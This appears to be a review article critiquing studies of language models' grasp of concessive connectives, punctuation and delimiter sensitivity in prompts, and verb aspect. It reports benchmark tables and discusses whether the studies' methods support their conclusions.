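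Another weakness of the time items is that their list of succession connectives includes "even though", on which the five best models did much worse than on the rest of the list. Brubaker and colleagues take this as a sign that the trouble with concession carries over to other uses of the same words. But Webber and colleagues explain that annotators of the Penn Discourse Treebank label "even though" only as concession, while "even before" and "even after" can also mark order in time. A sentence such as "Daxday happened even though Wugfest took place" does not make clear which event began first, so the low scores may come from a question without a definite answer.

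### The same test with real things

In a second experiment, Brubaker and colleagues used real things in the preference and example items. For each property, they listed things that have it and things that lack it. For leafy vegetables, they listed kale and spinach as having the property and asparagus and cucumbers as lacking it. For islands, they used Sicily as a positive case and Nevada as a negative one. The example items used familiar categories, such as birds, with sparrows as the example, and fish, with salmon.

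A model may be able to answer questions about real things from facts it learned in training. Suppose a speaker says, "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer kale to asparagus," and the question is whether kale is a leafy vegetable. A model could infer "yes" from "although" or recall the fact, and its answer doesn't show which it did. One model could therefore outscore another on such questions just because it had learned more facts.

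It is not enough to set the connective against the facts, as in "Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer kale to asparagus." A sensible reader might conclude that the speaker is wrong about kale, and "yes" would still be a reasonable answer. With an invented thing such as a wug, there are no facts to weigh against the speaker's words.

### Whether the concessive answers really follow

The scoring treats each correct answer as an entailment, meaning that it must be true if the speaker's sentence is true. If it were only the most natural reading, the speaker could take it back without contradiction. Brubaker and colleagues tried to prevent this by avoiding properties that come in degrees, such as having tall buildings, but they concede that perhaps no property is all-or-nothing. Several of the properties they used are still doubtful. Whether a place has mountains nearby depends on what counts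 as near, and their list of real places classes Oxford as a college town but not London, which has far more universities.

Even when a property is sharply defined, "although" does not guarantee that the unfamiliar thing has it. After "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes," the speaker could go on, "Wugs aren't leafy vegetables, but they taste just like spinach." The taste then supplies the conflict that "although" requires. So "yes" is the best answer to whether wugs are leafy vegetables, but it could be wrong.

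Too strict a standard probably does not explain why most of the models failed on the concessive items. A model that answered "no" whenever the sentence left any room for doubt would get about half of these items right, provided that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. But it should also score at about chance on the causal items, because those sentences leave similar room for doubt. Someone who prefers wugs "because I hate leafy vegetables" might add that wugs are leafy vegetables too, only milder ones. Most models scored above chance on the causal items.

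Some of the 12 prompts ask whether "we can conclude" that wugs are leafy vegetables, while others ask only whether the speaker's words "suggest" it. If strictness were the problem, models should do better with the looser questions. Brubaker and colleagues used the variation between prompts to calculate margins of error and did not compare strict questions with loose ones.

The researchers also do not report testing the items on people, so the correct answers rest on their own analysis. One example in the paper appears to have the wrong answer. It gives "wugs are not leafy vegetables" as the conclusion from "Although I prefer wugs to daxes, I hate leafy vegetables", but hating leafy vegetables conflicts with preferring wugs only if wugs are leafy vegetables. This may be a misprint, since the paper presents the sentence as a case where moving "although" leaves the conclusion unchanged. If the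 error was also in the scoring, it would have made some concession scores too low. It would not explain the failures on sentences like "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", for which the paper gives the right answer.

Testing careful readers on these items would show how many they answer as intended. Without that test, the chance-level scores show only that the models did not draw the same conclusions as four linguists, not that they failed where ordinary readers succeed.

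### Written reasoning and newer models

The reasoning model outperformed the two other 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 by an estimated 6 and 8 points on average. But Brubaker and colleagues acknowledge that it could also write at length before answering, while the others had to favour "Yes" or "No" at once. The gain could come from the additional training, from working through the sentence before answering, or from both. One could separate these effects by letting the instruction-tuned version write out its steps too, or by making the reasoning model answer immediately. The result on concession is more striking because the reasoning model stayed at chance even with this advantage.

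Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, compare levels of reasoning effort more fairly, although on different tasks. They ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, at a low and a high setting, changing only the effort. Their results show that extra reasoning can help a great deal with a connective, but not reliably. One task was to sort uses of "otherwise" into four meanings, such as an exception or an unwanted consequence. When the prompt defined each meaning and gave an example, high effort raised accuracy from 51.9% to 71.8%. Without definitions or examples, it made almost no difference (34.6% against 35.5%). On a set of sentences written to illustrate the different meanings of "just", accuracy was 65.6% at both settings, even with definitions and examples.

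Li and Carenini also asked models to name the relation between two stretches of text, choosing from 17 labels. On collections annotated in the style of the Penn Discourse Treebank, GPT-5-mini reached 47.4% at high effort. The best system trained specifically for the task, which has fewer than 4 billion parameters, reached 79.0%. Such systems learn the annotators' conventions from thousands of labelled examples, including how they distinguish contrast from concession, while GPT-5-mini had only the prompt. Many of the relations also have no connective, so the gap does not measure how well GPT-5-mini understands "although".

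Neither study tests the leading models of 2026. Brubaker and colleagues presented their work at a conference in March 2026, but their models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have at most 14 billion parameters. Li and Carenini used larger and newer models but did not test them on the items about wugs. The weakness on concession is therefore well documented only in small open models. Running the public test items on current frontier models could show whether they share it.

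## Punctuation and sentence boundaries in reasoning tests

A pair of commas can change the meaning of a sentence, and a model should take that change into account. A full stop marks the end of a unit of text, which can help a reader even when the words already make the boundary clear. Delimiters in a test prompt only affect its layout, so they should not change the answers.

### Commas that turn a clause into an aside

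The invented sentences "The students who revised passed" and "The students, who revised, passed" differ only in their commas. Without commas, "who revised" picks out some of the students, and others may not have revised. With commas, it describes all of them. The answer to "Did all the students revise?" is therefore "yes" with the commas and unknown without them.

*Discourse Sensitivity in Attraction Effects* (Kim and Davis, 2025) tested 25 models on this contrast, using an error that readers tend to miss instead of a direct question. In "The waitress who sat near the girls were unhappy", the verb should be "was", but people read "were" faster after "the girls" than after "the girl" because the nearby plural noun seems to match it. Commas around the clause remove this effect. The effect survives the commas in "The musicians, who the reviewer praise highly, will win a Grammy", because the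 musicians are the topic of the whole sentence.

For the models, Kim and Davis measured how much a plural noun lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb. In eight models, commas weakened this effect in the waitress sentences, as they do in people. In four of the eight, the effect also stayed about as strong in the musician sentences. Three others lost it there too, as would happen if they reacted only to the commas. None of the six instruction-tuned models was among the eight. All 25 models also failed the requirement that the nearby noun make no difference when the verb is correct.

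These were open models with at most 13 billion parameters, none newer than 2024. The test also measures how closely models resemble human readers, including the mistakes those readers make. A model with perfect grammar would fail because it would treat "were" as equally wrong after "girl" and "girls". The results therefore do not show how many of the models would answer the question about the students correctly.

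### Delimiters between solved examples

Su and colleagues, who found the 46-point spread for GPT-4o, also tested the same 30 delimiters on four open models. The table shows the best and worst scores on MMLU, and the spreads on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | Spread, MMLU | Spread, ARC-Challenge | Spread, CommonsenseQA |
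|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 40.1% ($) | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 | – | – |

Su and colleagues' own summary puts Qwen's MMLU spread at 23.5 points, but their full list contains a lower score, the one with "$".

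GPT-4o's spread comes mostly from two delimiters, the question mark and the colon. It scored lowest with the question mark, 48.9% with the colon, and at least 61.0% with each of the other 28. Without those two, its spread would be 17.6 points, slightly below that of the smallest Llama. The question mark was also the worst delimiter for Gemma on all three tests and for both Llamas on CommonsenseQA. The delimiter comes straight after the answer to a solved example, so a question mark turns "B" into "B?", which may look like a doubtful answer. Su and colleagues did not test this explanation.

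They conclude that a larger model is no steadier, but the comparison between the two Llamas is more mixed. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters, had a narrower spread than the smaller one on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but a wider one on CommonsenseQA. It still ranged from 35% to 75% on CommonsenseQA, so size clearly did not remove the problem.

Su and colleagues also write that changing the one character that separates the examples can put any model in the lead. On MMLU, Qwen beats Gemma by 5 points with "!" but loses by 8 points with "#". However, the small Llama never comes first when all three models get the same delimiter. It can lead only if the other two get less favourable ones.

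The effect was larger on tasks that a model can learn only from the examples. In one task, the models sorted bank customers' requests into categories with uninformative labels such as "class_00". The small Llama's accuracy was about 20% or 80%, depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. In another, the small Llama had to return the value paired with a given key in a list, and its accuracy ranged from 0 to 95%.

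Adding a line to the prompt that named the delimiter raised Qwen's average MMLU score across all 30 characters by 14.2 points, from 49.7% to 63.9%, and the Llamas' by just under 3. On CommonsenseQA, the Llamas gained 26 and 28 points. But the added line also described the examples as multiple-choice questions with answers, so those gains may not come only from naming the delimiter.

The spread of results did not always narrow when the average rose. In the full lists, Qwen's spread on MMLU shrank from 25.0 to 15.7 points, while the two Llamas' spreads hardly changed. On CommonsenseQA, the smaller Llama's spread grew from 29 to 46 points.

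One result suggests that models need not be so sensitive to delimiters. Su and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama further instruction training, once with ordinary data and once with randomly varied delimiters. Its MMLU scores then varied across delimiters by only about one point after the ordinary training and two points after the varied training. They count the varied training as a failure because it brought no consistent improvement. But even after ordinary training, the model was far steadier than the larger ones in the main experiment. The reason is unclear without its scores from before the extra training.

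### Wrong answers or unusable replies

A model can lose a point because it chose the wrong option or because the scoring program could not find an answer in its reply. For the open models, Su and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options, so every question produced an answer. The spreads of 16 to 29 points on MMLU therefore came from the delimiter changing which option ranked highest, not from unreadable replies.

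GPT-4o's figures are less certain. OpenAI's interface did not supply the probabilities, so Su and colleagues extracted the answers from the model's written replies. After their first extraction rule failed, they used one that looks for a letter at the start of the reply or after words such as "the answer is". This rule can miss some answers, such as a letter in bold type, and they do not report how many it missed. The 33.0% with "?" may therefore reflect both wrong answers and right ones that the program did not recognise.

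### Marking the end of each sentence

A delimiter between sentences can help a model. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) used a segmentation program to find sentence boundaries and inserted the tag `<seg>` after every sentence of the solved examples and the new question. The model tends to continue this pattern, separating the steps of its own answer with the tag. The table shows accuracy without and with the tag on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems) and DROP (questions that require combining facts from a passage).

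| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 64.4 → 70.0 | 73.9 → 81.7 | 53.3 → 54.3 | 38.1 → 50.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9 → 67.3 | 75.5 → 78.0 | 32.6 → 32.3 | 46.4 → 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 → 86.4 | 90.1 → 92.0 | 73.0 → 75.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0 → 74.8 | 95.0 → 95.3 | 89.4 → 90.6 | 75.1 → 79.1 |

Most of the large gains are in the two small models. On GSM8K, Qwen2 7B rose from 73.92% to 81.65%, about 100 more correct answers out of roughly 1,320. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 95.00% to 95.30%, about four answers, which is too few to be evidence of an effect. It had little room to improve on GSM8K, but it gained 4 points on DROP, where it had more room. Liu and colleagues ran the smaller models without the chat formatting that instruction-tuned models usually receive, so part of those models' gains may make up for an unfavourable prompt.

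Only distinctive markers, such as the "seg" tag and a row of four hash signs, raised scores above those for unmarked text on all three tests in this comparison. Plain words such as "and" often lowered scores, presumably because they could be part of the text. Adding a full stop or line break gave mixed results. Both are common in ordinary text, and full stops also appear in decimals and abbreviations, so an extra one is a less reliable sign of a boundary.

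Liu and colleagues then varied where the tag went. Placing it every 4 or 8 tokens hurt performance because it split sentences into pieces. Fixed intervals worked best at 32 to 64 tokens, close to the usual sentence length in the tests, but still did worse than placing the tag at real sentence boundaries. Placing the same number of tags at random positions gave a modest gain, so some of the benefit comes from having extra tokens and the rest from their position.

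One study argues that adding a tag to text helps a model reason step by step. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama model on text with tags and another on ordinary text. On MMLU, the model trained with tags did 1.1 points better when both models wrote out their reasoning and 0.7 points worse when the researchers read the answers from probabilities. These differences are small, and the largest gain in the study's table weakens the argument because it came on DROP, where the models did not write out reasoning steps. In that test, the tags may have helped mainly by separating the facts in the passage.

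### Removing the punctuation

If sentence boundaries help models, deleting punctuation should hurt their performance. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) removed all punctuation from the questions given to four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 → 39.1 | 42.0 → 37.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3 → 41.1 | 37.3 → 32.2 |
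| Llama 3 8B | 43.0 → 41.9 | 38.8 → 35.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 36.2 → 34.8 | 36.6 → 33.3 |

Deleting all punctuation lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 on BABILong, which hides a few relevant facts among up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. Sentence boundaries plausibly matter more in a long text, where a model has to keep many sentences apart. Razzhigaev and colleagues link the losses to the contextual information that models store at punctuation tokens. But deleting every mark can also change the content, such as by turning "3.5" into "35", so the losses are not a pure measure of how much the models rely on boundaries. Deleting common function words such as "the" and "and" lowered MMLU scores more, by 3.0 to 6.5 points.

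### When one full stop nearly doubles a score

The design of one unusual model explains why punctuation affects it. In *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama to save memory by compressing each sentence into a few special tokens. A simple rule inserts these tokens after every full stop, exclamation mark or question mark. When the model processes later sentences, it can use only the compressed versions of earlier ones.

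One test listed questions with numerical labels, such as "What is swap math?" followed by "label: 4" on a new line. The model compressed text in units that ended at punctuation marks such as full stops and question marks. Because the labels had no full stop, the model compressed each one together with the next question. Adding a full stop after each label made it a separate unit and nearly doubled the score.

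An ordinary language model has no such rule and can refer back to every earlier token, so the size of this effect does not carry over to other models. The effect still shows how a single punctuation mark can damage a whole test when it determines which label belongs to which question.

### Random noise in the question

Accidental spaces and typing errors usually have much smaller average effects. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool for making such edits and gives early results from a larger study, without naming the models. Tran edited the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge but not their answer options. Doubling some of the spaces lowered average accuracy by 0.34 percentage points, or about four questions. Realistic typing errors lowered it by 2.30 points, and confusing similar words, such as "off" for "of", lowered it by 0.85.

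Individual answers changed more than these averages show. Replacing words with similar, easily confused ones changed about fifty answers in each model. If all fifty changed between right and wrong, a net loss of 0.85 points would mean that about thirty answers went from right to wrong and twenty from wrong to right. Doubling the spaces in a question about which object is opaque also led one model to switch its answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

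In *ArithmAttack*, Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) inserted random punctuation marks at random positions in arithmetic problems, adding 10, 30 or 50 marks per 100 words. They tested eight open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which wrote out their reasoning before answering. These are the GSM8K results for four of the models.

| Model | Clean | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
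| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 73.8 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61.1 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.7 | 45.1 | 36.5 | 35.6 |

Across all eight models, accuracy fell by 0 to 5 points at the lowest level of noise and 3 to 14 at the highest. Here too, the net losses understate how many answers changed. Averaged over the three levels, Llama 3.1 failed 12.5% of the problems it had solved in their clean form, or about 10 in every 100 of all problems. Its accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, so about 7 in 100 must have gone from wrong to right. Abedin and colleagues do not report repeated runs on the clean problems, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

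The edits are described as harmless to meaning because a program that measures sentence similarity gave every edited problem a perfect score, but a program that ignores punctuation would do the same. A stray full stop can separate a number from the thing it counts, and with one added mark for every two words, some problems may be hard for people too.

Errors in extracting answers explain only part of the losses. When Abedin and colleagues checked replies by hand, they found that their program had missed the correct answer in at most 4% of cases for most models. The rate was higher for Mistral on GSM8K (9%) and for Zephyr, the weakest model, on a second set of problems (12.8%).

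### Why layout can matter more than noise

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied layout edits and noise edits to the same six multiple-choice tests. The layout edits put five quotation marks or five line breaks at each end of the prompt. The noise edits added spaces around punctuation, inserted runs of up to ten spaces after about one character in ten, or introduced typing errors into about half the words. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no solved examples.

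| Model | Quotation marks at the ends | Line breaks at the ends | Spaces around punctuation | Runs of spaces | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −6.5 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −0.8 | −0.1 | −3.7 | −4.5 | −9.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −4.6 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −16.5 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −21.6 | −3.3 | −1.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |

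Adding ten quotation marks outside the question lowered the two small models' scores far more than adding spaces around every punctuation mark inside it. With solved examples in the prompt, the quotation marks lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by 27.3 points.

One likely reason is that a layout edit is the same for every question. If it makes a model favour one answer letter or misread where the examples end, the same kind of error repeats across the test. Random noise falls in a different place each time, so the gains and losses it causes are more likely to cancel out in the average.

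The effect of a change in punctuation or spacing also depends on its position. A delimiter right after each solved example helps show what an answer looks like and where the next question starts. A doubled space in the middle of a question doesn't affect either of these cues, and the surrounding words still make the content clear.

Part of the contrast, however, comes from how researchers report their results. Su and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst of 30 delimiters, while Tran reports the average change from one kind of edit. On ARC-Challenge, which both used, Qwen 2.5 7B's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across the 30 delimiters, close to the 0.34 points that Tran reports for doubled spaces.

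Noise can also lower scores sharply when it breaks up words. The runs of spaces in Romanou and colleagues' test often fell inside words, which may explain why they lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score more than any other edit in the table. On a programming test, edits to the words of the prompt cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model copied the damaged words into its code, which then failed to run.

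Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, reversed the usual pattern. Changes at the ends of the prompt lowered their scores by at most 2 points, and heavy noise lowered them more. Written reasoning made Claude more accurate overall but only slightly more robust. Typing errors, deleted function words and extra spaces lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points with written reasoning and 2.8 without.

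## Verb tense and aspect

Changing a verb form often changes the correct answer, which most of the punctuation edits above did not do. In the earlier example, Ben either "built" a shed or "was building" one.

Both forms are in the past tense, but they differ in aspect, since "was building" is progressive. How much this matters depends on a third property, telicity. A telic phrase such as "build a house" describes something with a built-in endpoint, while an atelic one such as "run" does not. Telicity depends on the whole phrase, not just the verb, so "swim across the lake" is telic but "swim in a lake" is atelic.

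### The imperfective paradox

If a boy was running, it follows that he ran. Any part of a run is itself running, so a boy who stops after a minute has still run. Part of building a house is not building a house, so a builder who stops halfway has not built one. With PROG for the progressive and ⊨ for "entails":

PROG(run) ⊨ run

PROG(build a house) ⊭ build a house

Linguists call this the imperfective paradox. "Was building a house" seems to describe part of an event of building a house, but the whole event may never happen. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) starts from an answer that the linguist David Dowty proposed in the 1970s. On his account, the sentence is true if the house gets finished in every "inertia world", meaning every course of events in which nothing interrupts what is already under way. The real world need not be one of these. If a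 storm destroys a carpenter's half-built gazebo, he was still building a gazebo, because he would have finished it without the storm.

### A test with 200 verbs

Ma and Miyao turned the paradox into a test called ImperfectiveNLI. Its 400 items use 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs, each with and without an interruption. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "True" if the hypothesis must be true, "False" if the premise contradicts it, and "Unknown" otherwise. The examples here are slightly shortened.

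| Condition | Premise | Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telic, interrupted | The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | False |
| Atelic, interrupted | The athletes were running, but it started to hail. | The athletes ran. | True |
| Telic, open | The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown |
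| Atelic, open | The athletes were running. | The athletes ran. | True |

The main experiment tested seven instruction-tuned open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, none newer than 2025. The prompt told them to act as strict logicians and make no common-sense assumptions. The table shows the share of items on which each model answered "True", which is the right answer in the first column and the wrong one in the next two.

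| Model | Atelic, open | Telic, open | Telic, interrupted | Awareness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

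Six of the seven models labeled the gazebo and similar examples as complete in at least 94% of the cases where the text didn't make clear whether the work was finished. Even when the text described something that had stopped the work, the models labeled it as complete about half the time.

The last column measures whether a model treats the two kinds of verb differently:

awareness gap = accuracy on open atelic items − share of open telic items answered "True"

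Qwen 2.5 7B scores 0.97 − 0.53 = 0.44. A perfect model would score 1. A model that always answered "True" would score 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answered "Unknown" would score 0 − 0 = 0.

Models could get the near-perfect scores on verbs like "run" without understanding aspect, by following a simple rule that if someone was V-ing, then they V-ed. The rule gets every atelic item right and every telic item wrong. Six models answered the open items almost exactly as the rule would, so they would have earned top marks on a test with only atelic verbs.

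The models followed the rule less closely on the interrupted items. For five of the six, the interruption cut the share of "True" answers roughly in half, although Ma and Miyao write of models neglecting the context. The exception, Qwen, did best on the open items but accepted completion about as often with an interruption as without one (0.55 against 0.53).

Accuracy on the interrupted telic items was lower still, between 3% and 47%, because models also lost points by answering "Unknown". DeepSeek gave the correct answer on 4% of them, "True" on 47%, and other answers on about half. "Unknown" is much easier to defend than "True" here, since the carpenter could have started again after the storm.

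### Expecting success or following a rule

Ma and Miyao call the error a teleological bias, a tendency to assume that people reach their goals. They suggest that it comes from training texts, which tend to mention a goal when someone achieves it. The results on the open items do not show such a bias, because a model that applied the simple rule to every verb would make the same errors without any assumption about goals.

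Differences among the telic verbs are better evidence, since the rule treats them all alike. When the text reported an interruption, the models averaged 46% correct on verbs of motion towards a goal, such as "cross", 21% on changes of state, such as "melt", and 18% on verbs of creation, such as "build". Perhaps creation verbs suggest a finished object more strongly than motion verbs suggest arrival at a new location. But the test has only eight motion verbs, and each verb had its own interruption, so some interruptions may have ruled out completion more clearly than others. On the open items, which had no interruption, the models scored only about 7 points higher on motion verbs than on creation verbs.

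### Prompts that fix "build" and break "run"

Three other prompts were designed to correct the error. The first stated the linguistic rule for both kinds of verb, with examples. The second asked the model to reason first about whether the action had an endpoint and whether it was completed. The third asked it to list three situations in which the action takes place but the result does not follow. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on the open telic items, then on the open atelic ones.

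| Model | Main prompt | Rule stated | Reasoning first | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.36 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.47 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.97 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 0.02 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.20 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.10 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.98 |
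| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.24 |

The last prompt raised Gemma's accuracy on "build" from 6% to 100% but lowered its accuracy on verbs like "run" from 100% to zero. The model had therefore swapped one blanket answer for another, and its awareness gap fell from 0.06 to 0.00.

The prompt is partly responsible for the errors, because it asks for three situations in which the athletes were running but did not run. No such situations exist, so a model that follows the prompt has to invent them, which gives it three reasons to answer "Unknown". The prompt that asks for reasoning has a milder form of the same problem, because the question "Was it completed?" makes sense for a gazebo but is misleading for a run. One model wrote in its reasoning that the athletes' running was not explicitly completed,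 and it also put "were running" in the present tense.

Stating the rule in the prompt helped more than Ma and Miyao suggest when they describe a consistent trade-off. Llama's awareness gap rose from 0.00 to 0.54 with no loss on atelic verbs, Gemma's rose from 0.06 to 0.48, and Qwen's rose from 0.44 to 0.63. These three models could apply the distinction at least partly once the prompt supplied it, but Mistral and DeepSeek hardly changed. Four of the 200 test verbs ("build", "write", "run" and "sing") also appear as examples in the prompt, which is too few to account for gains of this size.

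### Larger models

Ma and Miyao also ran the main prompt on five sizes of Qwen 2.5.

| Parameters | "True" on open telic items | Accuracy, open telic | Accuracy, open atelic | Accuracy, interrupted telic | Awareness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 7 billion | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 14 billion | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 32 billion | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
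| 72 billion | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The smallest model accepted completion every time, while the 32-billion-parameter model was right on 91% of the open telic items. Unlike the prompts, the increase in size reduced accuracy on atelic verbs only slightly. Accuracy dips from 7 to 14 billion parameters and again from 32 to 72 billion, although the paper calls the relationship monotonic. The paper also describes the jump between 14 and 32 billion as a sudden emergence of the ability, but with five models from one family, the jump could equally reflect a difference in how those two models were trained.

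Accuracy improved less on the interrupted items. The largest model still got only 43% of them right, although the premise states what went wrong. The results by size do not show how many of its errors were "True" and how many were the more forgivable "Unknown".

### The evidence from embeddings

Ma and Miyao argue that models represent the difference between "was building" and "built" correctly and go wrong only when they draw the conclusion. As evidence, they compared the embeddings of the two verb forms (the lists of numbers that represent a phrase inside a network) using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If models confused the forms, verbs whose two forms have the most similar embeddings should cause the most errors. Instead, motion verbs had a higher median similarity than creation verbs (about 0.78, against 0.75) but caused fewer errors.

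This is weak support for such a broad conclusion. The embeddings came from BERT, a 2018 model that was not one of the seven, so they are not direct evidence of what Llama or Qwen represents. The correlation of −0.93 is based on only four verb classes and is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A similarity below 1 shows only that two phrases have different embeddings, as any two different phrases would, and not that the difference carries information about whether anyone finished the gazebo. Other work has found such information for tense. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that altering a single internal feature can switch a model's predictions between present and past.

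### What people answer

The correct answers in ImperfectiveNLI come from linguistic theory, and ordinary speakers often disagree with that theory. Three native speakers rated the sentences for grammar, fluency and clarity, but they were not asked whether the events described had been completed, such as whether the carpenter had built a gazebo.

Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024), in *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, asked 108 native English speakers about 50 verb phrases. For each phrase, participants used a slider from a certain no to a certain yes to judge whether a sentence such as "I was eating a strawberry" necessarily means that "I ate a strawberry" is true. For atelic phrases, nearly everyone said yes, as the theory predicts. The one exception was "enjoy your company", perhaps because a person insulted at the end of an evening may deny having enjoyed it.

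The theory predicts a no for telic phrases, but only four of the 30 drew a clear no: "write a novel", "find a parking spot", "reach the summit" and "return home". Fourteen leaned towards yes, and participants were divided on the other 12. Even "build a house", the textbook example, did not get a clear no. Pruś and colleagues think that many participants were judging how likely the person was to finish, since people are much more likely to give up on writing a novel than on eating a strawberry. One participant described reasoning this way.

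To check that explanation, *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity* (Pruś, Steedman and Lopez, 2025) then adds an interruption to each sentence, so that a bird now steals the strawberry. Answers shifted significantly towards no for almost half of the phrases like "build a house", which describe an extended process with an endpoint. Answers for "write a novel" had little room to shift. Opinion stayed divided on "read a book", even though the speaker had lost interest and never finished the last chapter. Someone who has spent an afternoon with a book can say "I read a book" without having finished it. Likewise, "I walked up a mountain" can describe where the walk took place, whether or not the speaker reached the top.

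These results only partly excuse the models' errors, because the prompt told the models to reason strictly and offered "Unknown" as an answer, while the people got neither the instruction nor the option. Still, we can't conclude that the models are worse than people at this, since no one has given people the 400 items. The results also cast doubt on some of the labels. ImperfectiveNLI counts "read" and "dry" among its telic verbs, but Pruś and colleagues use "dry" as an example of a verb whose endpoint is unclear, because washing that is still damp has already dried a little.

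In the 2025 study, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same questions with and without the interruption. The table gives the percentage of "Yes" answers for some of the phrases.

| Phrase | No context | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| build a house | 0 | 0 |
| boil an egg | 25 | 0 |
| eat a strawberry | 94 | 0 |
| drink a pint of beer | 94 | 0 |
| read a book | 0 | 85 |
| cook at home | 100 | 65 |
| study history | 25 | 100 |

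Across all 20 phrases of the "build a house" type, GPT-4 answered yes 38% of the time without context and 5% of the time after an interruption. "Read a book" accounts for nearly all of the 5%. GPT-4 therefore did not share the small models' tendency to call interrupted work complete, although its questions were different and allowed only yes or no. Someone who was studying history has studied it, even if they were interrupted, but GPT-4 usually answered no until the prompt mentioned an interruption. Its answers also changed much more than people's did. On boiling a lobster, they went from 79% yes to none, while human answers shifted but stayed mixed.

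### Aspect inside a story

A reader of a story has to keep track of which events are over. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on this with 16 short stories that linguists had written for experiments on people. The models were GPT-4o and six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each story had two versions. In one story, for example, Lena either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs. At the end of the story, the model judged a phrase such as "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs" as true, false, both or impossible to decide. Each question was worded or formatted in 30 different ways.

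| Verb form | Phrase | Expected answer | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ran | downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| ran | not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| was running | downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| was running | not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

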